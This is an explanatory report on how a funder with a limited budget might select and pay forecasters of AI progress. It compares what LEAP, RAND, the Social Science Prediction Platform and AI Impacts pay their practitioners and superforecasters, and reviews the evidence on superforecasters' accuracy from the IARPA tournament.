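# How to select and pay expert forecasters of AI progress on a limited budget

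## What a panel of AI forecasters is, and what its members are paid

A panel of AI forecasters is a fixed group of people who repeatedly answer questions about the future of AI, mostly with probabilities and other numbers that can later be checked against events. Some questions are narrow, such as how well the best AI model will score on a particular mathematics test by a particular date. Others are broad, such as how much AI will change society by 2040. Foundations and policy research institutes pay for these panels because their plans depend on how fast AI advances, and because numbers from many people are easier to compare and check than remarks in interviews.

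Some panel members are practitioners, who work on AI or study it professionally, such as researchers at AI companies, computer scientists, economists who study AI, and AI policy specialists. Published surveys usually call them "experts". Others are superforecasters, who have a measured record of very accurate forecasts, whatever the subject. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament on world politics sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment. Some panels also put their questions to members of the public for comparison. AI forecasters, which are AI systems that research a question and give a probability without human help, can now do some of the same work for less money.

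A funder with a limited budget has to decide whom to ask, what to pay them and how often to ask again. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for example, pays a practitioner about twenty times as much as a member of the public for completing the same survey.

LEAP is the best-documented panel of this sort, and most of the public evidence on fees comes from it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, has run it since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Roughly once a month, LEAP sends out a survey with five or six forecasting questions. Each survey is one round, which LEAP calls a "wave". Over the first three rounds, 339 practitioners finished at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the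 AI industry and 68 economists. So did 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

### Questions, resolution and scores

A forecasting question needs an answer that nobody can dispute afterwards, so its writer specifies a source and a date. Once that date arrives, the organisers use the source to settle the question. This is called resolution. In its first round, LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and in 2030. It defined autonomous vehicles as those that can drive without human intervention, at least under certain conditions. If LEAP had asked only whether robotaxis would be "common" by 2030, a sceptic and an enthusiast could both have claimed to be right.

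After a question resolves, organisers usually score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that autonomous vehicles will provide at least a fifth of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. The score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if that happens, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a sensible 80% forecast should fail one time in five, so organisers average over many questions.

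The squaring has a purpose. Say a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *q*. The score that this person should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if they say so, and a worse one of 0.20 if they round up to 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

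Many questions about AI ask for a quantity instead of a yes or no. For these, LEAP usually asks for three estimates: a middle one, a low one that the forecaster thinks the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that the forecaster thinks it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The scoring rule, which is also proper, penalizes misses on the low and high estimates more in one direction than the other. For example, a forecaster might give a low estimate of 20% of ride-hailing trips. If the true figure is 10%, the penalty is three-quarters of the ten-point miss, or 7.5. If it is 30%, the penalty is a quarter of the miss, or 2.5, because a low estimate should be below the result most of the time. These weights are reversed for the high estimate.

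### What LEAP pays

LEAP pays practitioners $166.67 per survey, or $2,000 for answering all 12 in a year. It pays superforecasters $83.33 per survey and members of the public $8. Someone who skips a month loses only that month's payment. LEAP also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations, but the figures below don't include them.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports how many people answered in the round that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. The bills for one round and the hourly rates in the table are this report's own calculations, based on that number and the fees and median times that Murphy and colleagues publish.

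| Group | Answered Wave 2 | Fee per survey | Fee bill for the round | Median time per survey, first three rounds | Fee per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practitioners | 277 | $166.67 | $46,167 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | 58 | $83.33 | $4,833 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| General public | 1,022 | $8.00 | $8,176 | 29 minutes | $17 |
| Total | 1,357 | | $59,176 | | |

The hourly rates are upper limits because LEAP's survey platform stops its clock when someone leaves the page, even to look something up for a question. A practitioner who spent as much time reading elsewhere as on the page would earn about $114 an hour. Superforecasters probably do more of this outside research than practitioners, which would put their true rate further below $56. The public's rate also depends on which time estimate is used. Murphy and colleagues quote $13.71 an hour, which implies a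 survey of about 35 minutes.

Even so, superforecasters spend twice as long as practitioners for half the money. They also write more, with 47% of their written explanations running past 100 words, compared with 25% of practitioners'. LEAP tells practitioners to expect 30 to 40 minutes, and the typical practitioner spends slightly longer.

Practitioners received 78% of the fees. Wave 2 had five forecasting questions, so LEAP paid about $9,200 per question for the practitioners' answers and about $970 for the superforecasters' (author's calculation). For the question on the share of US electricity that AI will use, for example, each person gave three estimates for each of 2027, 2030 and 2040, and explained them in writing. The median practitioner expected 7% in 2030 and the median superforecaster 6%. Whether the practitioners' answers are worth more than nine times the price of the superforecasters'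 depends on which group turns out to be more accurate, and on how many of the 277 practitioners a funder needs.

Twelve rounds of this size a year would cost about $710,000 in fees, but LEAP took about eleven months to run its first eight. Wave 8 closed on 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). At Wave 2's head counts, eight rounds cost roughly $473,000 (author's calculation), and a practitioner who answered all of them earned $1,333.

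Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, recommended $1,071,000 over two years, or $535,500 a year, to the Forecasting Research Institute to set up the panel. Fees for eight rounds would use nearly nine-tenths of a year's money and leave about $62,000 for everything else, less than the cost of one experienced researcher. The grant is therefore very unlikely to have been meant to fund the whole project, and Murphy and colleagues also thank a second donor, Craig Falls.

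### What other projects pay

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts to support the RAND Corporation's policy research, pays a small group of professionals. According to its *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, the 2025 group received $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work. That works out to $20 to $25 an hour, less than half of what LEAP's superforecasters earn and about a tenth of the practitioners' rate. Their duties are also heavier. RAND expects a new or revised forecast with written reasons every week, or at least every two weeks, and may direct them to questions that too few people have answered. Under the initiative's rules, it recruits them mainly from its own site, based on their accuracy and participation over the past year.

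Over a year, a RAND professional gives 96 to 120 hours for $2,400, while a LEAP practitioner gives about 9 hours for $2,000. At RAND's rate, the $46,167 that LEAP owed its practitioners for Wave 2 would have paid for some 230 months of a professional's work, or around 2,000 hours. LEAP got about 200 hours (author's calculations). RAND's forecasters work on policy questions generally, and few of them could tell a funder what goes on inside an AI company. But for questions that need steady attention more than inside knowledge, RAND's rate is roughly what a proven forecaster costs.

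Academics also accept low rates, at least for some work. The Social Science Prediction Platform asks researchers to predict the results of social science studies before they come out. According to its page *About the Forecasting Panel*, the platform offered graduate students, faculty and other researchers on its second panel $200 for each six months in which they completed at least 80% of its surveys. If there were 20 surveys in six months, a member who completed the required 16 would earn $12.50 per survey (author's calculation). Members who stayed for a year and finished in the more accurate half received another $300. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2026), in *Apply to join the SSPP Forecasting Panel!*, invited applications for a third panel in June 2026, so the arrangement seems to attract enough people to continue. The low pay may be enough because the surveys are close to these researchers'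 usual work and graduate students' time costs less than professors'.

Another option is to survey many practitioners once. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered each $50 or a charitable donation of the same value. It received 2,778 responses, 15% of the working email addresses contacted. If every respondent took the reward, the total cost was $138,900, a little more than two LEAP rounds (author's calculation). Per response, that is less than a third of what LEAP pays practitioners. However, the survey was a single snapshot, and each respondent saw only a random part of the questionnaire. Many of the questions concerned events decades away, so the answers to them will not help identify good forecasters soon.

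A tournament organiser instead fixes the prize money in advance and divides it according to accuracy, so the bill is the same whether fifty people enter or five thousand. The entrants bear the risk, and most will earn nothing. Open Philanthropy contracted the forecasting company Hypermind to work with Metaculus, another forecasting platform, on a tournament about AI hardware, benchmark scores, research trends and economic effects. The contract was worth $121,124, according to the copy of the foundation's grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind*. That would pay for about two LEAP rounds. It covered the whole tournament, including Hypermind's services, so the entrants could win less than the full amount.

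| Project | Whom it pays | Fee | What the fee works out at (author's calculations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP | AI practitioners | $2,000 a year | $227 an hour at most |
| LEAP | Superforecasters | $1,000 a year | $56 an hour at most |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Proven forecasters | $200 a month | $20–25 an hour |
| Social Science Prediction Platform | Academics and graduate students | $200 per six months | $12.50 a survey, if 20 appear |
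| Grace and colleagues | Published AI researchers | $50, once | $50 a response |

### What a practitioner's time is worth

The opportunity cost of a survey is the value of whatever the panel member would otherwise have done with the time, such as paid work, research, or an evening at home. If the fee is below that value, the member is in effect donating the difference, and people with more valuable time donate more for the same fee.

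LEAP's $227 an hour comes to about $455,000 over a 2,000-hour working year. Most professors and think-tank researchers earn much less, so the fee probably covers their time. Senior researchers at leading AI companies, who take part of their pay in shares, can earn several times $455,000. The table shows the shortfall at four levels of pay, which are round numbers for illustration. The other figures are the author's calculations. Consultants can read the second column as the rate they charge clients.

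| Annual pay | Pay per hour | Value of 44 minutes | Share that LEAP's fee covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | $100 | $73 | More than all of it |
| $500,000 | $250 | $183 | 91% |
| $1,000,000 | $500 | $367 | 45% |
| $3,000,000 | $1,500 | $1,100 | 15% |

Paying everyone the rate in the last row, $1,100 a survey, would have raised the cost of one round for the 277 practitioners of Wave 2 from $46,167 to $304,700. Two such rounds would cost more than a year of LEAP's main grant. A funder could still pay that rate to a handful of people.

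Pay is only a rough guide to opportunity cost, though. A salaried researcher who fills in a survey in the evening loses no salary. Some people enjoy forecasting, or want policymakers to hear their view of AI, and would take part for less than their usual rate or for nothing. Twenty of LEAP's industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and it is unlikely that $166.67 was the main attraction for all of them.

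LEAP's invitation lists give a rough idea of how reluctant the busiest people are to join. About 11% of the 881 policy specialists on the lists took part (96 people), compared with 3.5% of the 1,640 people on the industry lists (57 people). The industry group later grew to 76 because LEAP re-sorted members by their current jobs. The rate was about 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people LEAP originally set out to reach, but 8% of those who answered the first round.

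One would expect this pattern if a flat fee is worth least to the best-paid people, but it could have other causes. Industry staff may fear breaking confidentiality rules, and Murphy and colleagues mention that several panel members skip certain questions because they have inside information. Think-tank researchers also have a professional interest in predictions about AI policy, which an engineer may lack. Since LEAP offered all practitioners the same amount, its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. To find out, an organiser would have to randomly offer different fees to similar people and compare how many accept at each fee.

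Some funders also have to consider the time that forecasting takes from other work, which no fee gives back. A foundation that funds AI safety work, for example, would like safety researchers to spend their hours on safety research, and every hour on a survey comes out of that or out of their free time. One round of LEAP takes about 200 practitioner hours at the recorded times, so twelve rounds take about 2,400 hours, more than one person's working year (author's calculation). The loss is probably smaller than that total suggests, because it is spread over 277 people at less than an hour a month each, and most people can find 44 minutes without giving up anything important. A panel that asked ten leading safety researchers for a day a month would take less time in total but might do more damage to safety research.

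### Costs other than fees

Recruiting forecasters can be slow. LEAP sent about 29 invitations for each industry member it gained and 9 for each policy specialist. It wanted its initial lists to include 550 technical staff from well-funded AI companies but could identify only 370, partly because the financial database it used had no contact details for some of the largest firms. Referrals from people already invited added another 172 names, all of which had to be checked against the entry requirements. Grace and colleagues did similar work for a one-time survey. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 failed. They then sent an advance notice, an invitation and up to five reminders. They also needed an outside company to send out the rewards, and in some countries could offer only a charitable donation.

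Writing questions also costs money. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting organisation Sage $7,275 in November 2024 to help create a set of questions on AI progress in 2025 (Longterm Wiki, 2026), which equals the fees for about 44 practitioner surveys. A single bad question can cost more. One of the six questions in LEAP's third round asked how much of their classroom time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutors. Forecasters read it in opposite ways, so the organisers threw out the answers. At Wave 2's head counts and fees, a sixth of a round costs about $9,900 (author's calculation). Spending extra on testing questions before a round looks like good value, especially as the cost of testing does not rise with the size of the panel, while the cost of a failed question does.

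Someone also has to read what the panel writes. Over three rounds, LEAP's members wrote 1.7 million words of explanation, more than 600,000 of them from practitioners and superforecasters. Reading those 600,000 words at 250 words a minute takes 40 hours, before any analysis. LEAP uses a mix of human and AI judges to pick the best explanations for prizes.

Resolution is the cost most likely to surprise a funder, because much of it comes after the survey ends. Resolving a question takes minutes when a reputable source publishes the figure, but the source can change. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, relies on Epoch's published scores. If Epoch changed the problems, LEAP would have to commission someone to test the leading models on the original ones. If Epoch stopped publishing credible results, LEAP would need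 the judgment of at least three outside specialists.

LEAP intends to settle questions that have no public answer by asking its own panel, on the resolution date, for a best estimate of the true value. Other questions are about the panel itself. In Wave 8, LEAP asked members for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. LEAP defined artificial general intelligence as commercially available AI that outdoes top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of human labour. To settle such a question, someone must still be running and paying a LEAP panel when the time comes.

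LEAP has committed to running for at least three years. Its largest known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In February 2026, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting, the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would back fewer of the projects under review than it had planned. The closure may not affect LEAP, whose grant came under a different heading, the risks of advanced AI, but anyone starting a new panel has one fewer source of money.

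## The case for paying senior AI practitioners

Practitioners received more than three-quarters of LEAP's fees in its second round. The panel's organizers have a case for this spending, which starts with the people who will use the forecasts. A minister or foundation president who has to decide something about AI usually asks a well-known computer scientist, an economist or someone at a think tank, and gets one person's hunch. Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and to ask each for dated numerical forecasts. Policymakers then get several hundred expert opinions and can see how much they disagree.

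Practitioners should also know more. People who train models for a living see results before the public does and have watched promising ideas fail, so they ought to know which obstacles are real. LEAP's practitioners wrote down some of this knowledge, in more than 460,000 words over the first three rounds, or about 92 words per answer. In the second round, they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, of which only one had then been solved. One respondent wrote that matching expert mathematicians and beating them may be different problems for AI. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) needs exercises with a way of scoring the answers, and the respondent thought that developers had not yet managed this for work beyond expert level. A reason like this is more useful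 than a bare "20%" because readers can look for signs that a laboratory has built such exercises.

People can give good reasons for bad forecasts. A mathematician wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do the creative work these problems demand. Another respondent thought the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was especially well suited to AI-supported exploration. The median practitioner gave a 60% chance by 2040. Both respondents' explanations sounded well informed, and a funder reading them in 2025 could not easily have told which respondent to trust.

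Practitioners also help write questions. In its first round, LEAP asked members to name the main cognitive limitations of AI systems. It turned their answers into a list, which included hallucination (plausible but false statements), and in the next round asked what share of the panel would call each one serious at the end of 2030. A survey company with no contacts in the field would probably have written a worse list.

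Grace and colleagues are careful not to claim that practitioners forecast well. They call their 2,778 respondents "AI experts, not forecasting experts", and in the 2024 preprint of the same work they add that they knew of no unusual forecasting skill in the group. They cite earlier research in which subject specialists predicted poorly, and they found more reason for doubt in their own data. Answers to many questions were so far apart that few could be near the truth, and changes in wording moved the averages by decades. They do argue that researchers' familiarity with the technology makes them some of the best-placed people to offer an educated guess, for use alongside hardware trends, economic models and the views of forecasting specialists. This supports buying some practitioners' forecasts, but it is a much weaker reason to give practitioners three-quarters of the budget.

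### A few hundred people often, or thousands rarely

LEAP surveys the same few hundred people about once a month. The alternative is to survey as much of the field as possible every few years. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed published AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the 2023 answers were still the newest in print two years after the team collected them.

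A large sample lets a survey cover many questions. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Each person saw only four, and the team still collected around 250 estimates per task. LEAP's 277 practitioners, divided the same way, would have produced about 28 per task (author's calculation).

The team could also test its own wording. It asked half of the respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first group put the even-odds date 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The team also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. The even-odds date was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. A team that tried only one wording would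 have published one of these dates without knowing how much it depended on the phrasing.

Because the survey is infrequent, its forecasts can go out of date between editions. From 2016 to 2022, the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, it jumped to 2047. A funder who relied on the 2022 figure in late 2023 was using a date 13 years later than the field's current estimate.

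The large survey also reaches a different set of authors each time, so changes in its results could partly reflect who answered. Grace and colleagues checked one possible cause, the expansion from two venues to six in 2023, and found that authors from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. LEAP can compare members' answers with their own earlier ones. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-round question for the first time, asking again about AI's effect on society by 2040.

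The large survey offers little support for paying *senior* people in particular. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. This is only one question, and nobody can check the answers soon. But if the pattern holds more widely, a recent PhD paid $50 would give an opinion much like that of a famous professor, whom LEAP pays $166.67.

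### How LEAP chooses its practitioners

Most surveys of AI experts before LEAP found participants through conference proceedings, which leaves out most economists and policy researchers, as well as engineers who don't publish. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues drew up separate lists of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists.

They looked for computer scientists in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly citations. They took AI papers from 2012 onwards with at least 30 citations and invited the 200 authors with the most total citations. That ranking favours long careers, so they added the 100 authors with the most citations per year among those who had first published within the past 12 years.

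More young researchers came from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. LEAP scored each accepted paper by multiplying each reviewer's rating by that reviewer's stated confidence, adding up the products and dividing by the number of reviews raised to the power 0.9. The exponent slightly favours papers with more reviews, so a paper with five reviews scores about 5% higher than one with three if their average products are equal (author's calculation). LEAP then invited the top papers' lead authors, 40 from the latest edition of each conference and fewer from earlier years.

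The economists came from a similar search of RePEc, a database of economics papers, for highly cited work on AI, technological change and growth. LEAP added 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a standing group of prominent economists.

Citations are a poor guide to who matters inside an AI company, so LEAP found industry experts through the models they had worked on. It ranked laboratories by the computing power they had used in training and by their position on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. It then looked up the named contributors to the laboratories' latest models, aiming for ten people from each of the top five laboratories and six from each of the next ten. It also picked technical staff at random from private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Waymo and Databricks. For policy experts, it combined two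 published lists of think tanks into 62 organisations or teams and chose five research staff at random from each.

LEAP also recruited from two smaller sources that were not specific to any of the four communities. It invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. It also asked invitees to recommend others, including two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which is a simple way to avoid a panel made up of one person's friends. A recommended candidate had to meet the entry rule for one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations, or more than 300 if still a PhD student or postgraduate researcher. These thresholds excluded only seven of the recommended candidates who enrolled.

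LEAP then needed more people, so it invited extra staff from the think tanks with the lowest response rates and from the best-funded companies, along with speakers and attendees at conferences on the economics of AI. This expanded the lists from 1,773 names to 4,013 (author's calculation). LEAP still used the original lists to define the group it aimed to describe.

### Who agreed to take part

About 7% of the people on the expanded lists took part (author's calculation). The 2023 survey of AI authors had a 15% response rate, but it was a one-time survey that took about 15 minutes. Murphy and colleagues compared first-round respondents with the people on the original lists.

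| Characteristic | Original lists | First-round respondents | Respondents after reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Has ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Prominent experts did join LEAP. Among the most-cited computer scientists, those who took part averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for everyone invited. Of the 68 economists on the panel, 54 are professors. But staff of the top laboratories made up only 8% of respondents, or fewer than 30 people (author's calculation). LEAP therefore has few members from the group for which the argument about early knowledge is strongest.

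Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and one of its causes is reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI. LEAP counted people as having ties to the movement if they or their employer had received its funding, if they endorsed it, or if their work focused on AI safety or similar risks. Although this test is deliberately broad, the share of people with such ties was twice as high among respondents as among invitees, so readers may suspect that the panel's forecasts reflect the movement's views rather than the field's.

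LEAP corrected for the imbalances by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Every respondent starts with one vote, and the analyst adjusts the votes to match the target for one characteristic. For example, giving people with ties to Effective Altruism half a vote each and everyone else about 1.2 votes reduces the first group's share from 28% to 14% (author's calculation). The analyst then does the same for age, which slightly upsets the first match, and repeats the adjustments until every characteristic is close to its target. LEAP raked on experience, age, ties to Effective Altruism, gender, continent, education and employment at a top laboratory, and gave each of the four communities a quarter of the total vote.

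In each of the first three rounds, the median change in the practitioners' answers was zero, and at least half of the changes were between −0.09 and 0.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the individual forecasts were spread). The largest change in any answer was 0.38 standard deviations. The extra respondents with ties to Effective Altruism therefore seem to have had little influence on the headline numbers.

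Raking makes the laboratory staff who answered count for about twice as much, but it doesn't show what their colleagues who declined would have said. If the researchers closest to the newest models are the most likely both to decline and to expect fast progress, the weighted median will forecast progress that is too slow, and no check on LEAP's own data would reveal the error. Murphy and colleagues accept that the characteristics they weight by may not capture all the variation in opinion.

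The large survey has faced a similar suspicion. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers worried that the results leaned towards alarm, partly because of how the questions were framed and partly because AI Impacts had taken money from funders who promote Effective Altruism. AI Impacts has a fairly strong answer. Its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients could not know that the survey would ask about human extinction. Zeal is also unlikely to have driven the answers of respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

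Response rates still varied between groups. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of it. People with first degrees from Asia tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so the survey's forecasts would have been earlier if more of them had answered.

### Describing opinion and predicting events

LEAP's selection process doesn't consider whether candidates have made correct predictions before. Citations, a job at a laboratory or a place on a magazine's list show that other people pay attention to someone, but they don't guarantee that the person is right about 2030. Defenders of these surveys reply that it is worth knowing what experts believe even if the experts turn out to be wrong.

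To describe expert opinion, an organiser needs a defined population and a sample that resembles it, including the members who forecast poorly. If the aim is to predict events, the panel no longer has to resemble the population, so the organiser can drop poor forecasters and give good ones extra weight. LEAP's reweighting, which raises laboratory staff from 8% of the vote to 16%, describes the people on the original lists more accurately, but it improves prediction only if laboratory staff forecast better than the rest.

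Knowing what practitioners think can be useful even when they are wrong. AI Impacts notes that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worried about it causing human extinction, but its surveys showed that many researchers did. LEAP's first three rounds showed that the median practitioner expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. A legislator who has heard only from those executives would want to know that, whoever proves to be right. Superforecasters can't supply this information, however accurate their forecasts, because it is about what practitioners think.

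This defence covers only part of what LEAP does. LEAP pays prizes for accuracy, and Open Philanthropy's notice of the grant behind it, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, describes experts "who will forecast developments in AI capabilities". Most readers who learn that the median practitioner expects something by 2030 will also take it as a prediction. If the forecasts turn out to be inaccurate, the organisers can't fairly say that they only meant to describe opinion.

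Expert opinion is also hard to describe accurately. LEAP's first round set out three futures, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked members to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each one best matched the world. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. The pseudonymous writer titotal objected to this reading in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A member who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% while thinking rapid progress almost impossible. The institute revised its report. Another critic, commenting on titotal's post, argued that even the "slow" future described a great deal of progress, which could have skewed the answers.

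LEAP is an expensive model to copy for a funder who mainly wants to know what the field believes. Describing opinion requires no accuracy prizes and probably few famous participants, and a survey at $50 per person can reach thousands of people. Monthly rounds are worth paying for if opinion shifts as fast as it did between 2022 and 2023. A funder who wants predictions needs practitioners with a record of past forecasts, which LEAP did not require of anyone it invited as a practitioner.

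## The case for paying people with a record of accurate forecasts

Citations and job titles identify prominent people, but the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers think a funder who wants predictions should look instead at the accuracy of each person's past forecasts. They led the Good Judgment Project, the research team that first called its best volunteers "superforecasters". They believe organisers can measure forecasting skill and that it lasts from one year to the next. Superforecasters also cost less, since LEAP pays them half what it pays practitioners for the same survey. Most of the evidence about their skill comes from one tournament.

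### How the tournament found them

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Each of its four seasons lasted about nine months and had 85 to 147 questions that eventually resolved. The typical question stayed open for less than three months.

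The Good Judgment Project won every year. It recruited thousands of volunteers through email lists, professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and before starting they spent about two hours on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and another hour on training. In the first season, anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a $150 gift certificate. The payment later rose to $250, plus $100 for people returning from an earlier season.

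The project assigned volunteers to work alone, to work in teams that could share information, or to trade in a prediction market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The traders used play money, and the project ranked them by their earnings. It ranked everyone else by Brier score, averaged over every day a question was open. Volunteers who skipped a question received the typical score of their group, which removed most of the advantage of answering only easy questions. At the end of each season, the top 2% of each group became superforecasters.

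ACE used the original version of the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the version described earlier. It runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The ACE and Good Judgment scores below are on this scale.

### Whether the skill lasts

Even if everyone were guessing, someone would finish in the top 2%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that superforecasters who owed their rank mostly to luck should have fallen back towards the average in the following season. If rank depended only on luck, about one in fifty would have scored well enough to qualify again.

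*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites two figures from *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years was 0.65. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one year's accuracy perfectly predicted the next year's, and 0 that it had no predictive value.) Forecasters who were accurate on one kind of question also tended to be accurate on others, whether the questions differed by region, format or duration. This matters to a funder who wants to hire people with records in world politics to forecast AI.

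Forecasting skill looks less stable among people who did well without reaching the top. In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared the rankings of ordinary forecasters across seasons and found correlations of 0.37 and 0.44. With those correlations, someone who beat 90% of the group in one season could expect to beat only 65% to 68% of it in the next (author's calculation). The analysis left out promoted forecasters, and removing the best performers from a group tends to lower the correlation. The rankings of prediction-market traders were even less consistent, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18, probably because one large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's ranking for the season.

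The project also helped superforecasters by putting them in teams with one another. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) concluded that they were "partly discovered and partly created". In the third season, superforecasters who had already spent a year in these teams scored better than those newly promoted from working alone, at about 0.171 compared with 0.196. They may have improved with practice, or the less committed may have dropped out. Either way, a funder who hires superforecasters to fill in surveys alone may lose some of what made them so accurate in ACE. RAND's professionals work in small teams, which seems closer to the original arrangement.

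### Small elite groups against larger crowds

A funder buys the combined forecast of a group, and a large crowd can be accurate even if its members are not, because many of their errors cancel out. So a few very good forecasters may not beat several hundred ordinary ones. Atanasov, Mellers, Tetlock and others tested this with the 136 questions of ACE's fourth season. They compared two groups of superforecasters and two of ordinary forecasters. One group of each kind traded in a prediction market, and the other worked in teams and stated probabilities directly.

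| Group | People | Brier score of the combined forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters in a market | 122 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary forecasters in a market | 404 | 0.215 |
| Superforecasters in teams | 139 | 0.156 |
| Ordinary forecasters in teams | 430 | 0.203 |

The superforecasters scored about 21% better overall, although they were outnumbered by more than three to one. Whether forecasters used a market or worked in teams made no statistically significant difference. The superforecasters in the market worked independently and still won, which helps to answer the worry about teamwork.

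The combined forecasts of the two kinds of group were about equally well calibrated, so events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The superforecasters were better at discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't. Discrimination is more useful to a funder, because a group can be perfectly calibrated by giving every event its long-run average probability, and those forecasts wouldn't help anyone make a decision.

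Atanasov and his colleagues then tested smaller numbers of superforecasters. The team forecasts in the table came from an algorithm that gave extra weight to people with better records and made the combined probability more extreme. A simple average of all ten superforecaster teams scored 0.166. With only two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the average score was 0.176, and all ten pairs of teams they tried beat the 0.203 that the algorithm got from 430 ordinary forecasters.

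At LEAP's rate, 28 superforecasters would cost $2,333 a round, about 5% of what LEAP owed its practitioners for Wave 2 (author's calculation). However, these small groups did well partly because they worked hard. The average superforecaster answered more than 70% of the questions and made more than five forecasts on each, whereas a LEAP survey usually collects one set of answers from each participant.

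Some of the superforecasters' advantage must also be due to experience, because all of them had at least one season of practice, while 62% of the ordinary forecasters had only just joined. A funder who kept an ordinary panel for several years could expect the gap to narrow, but would be paying hundreds of people in the meantime.

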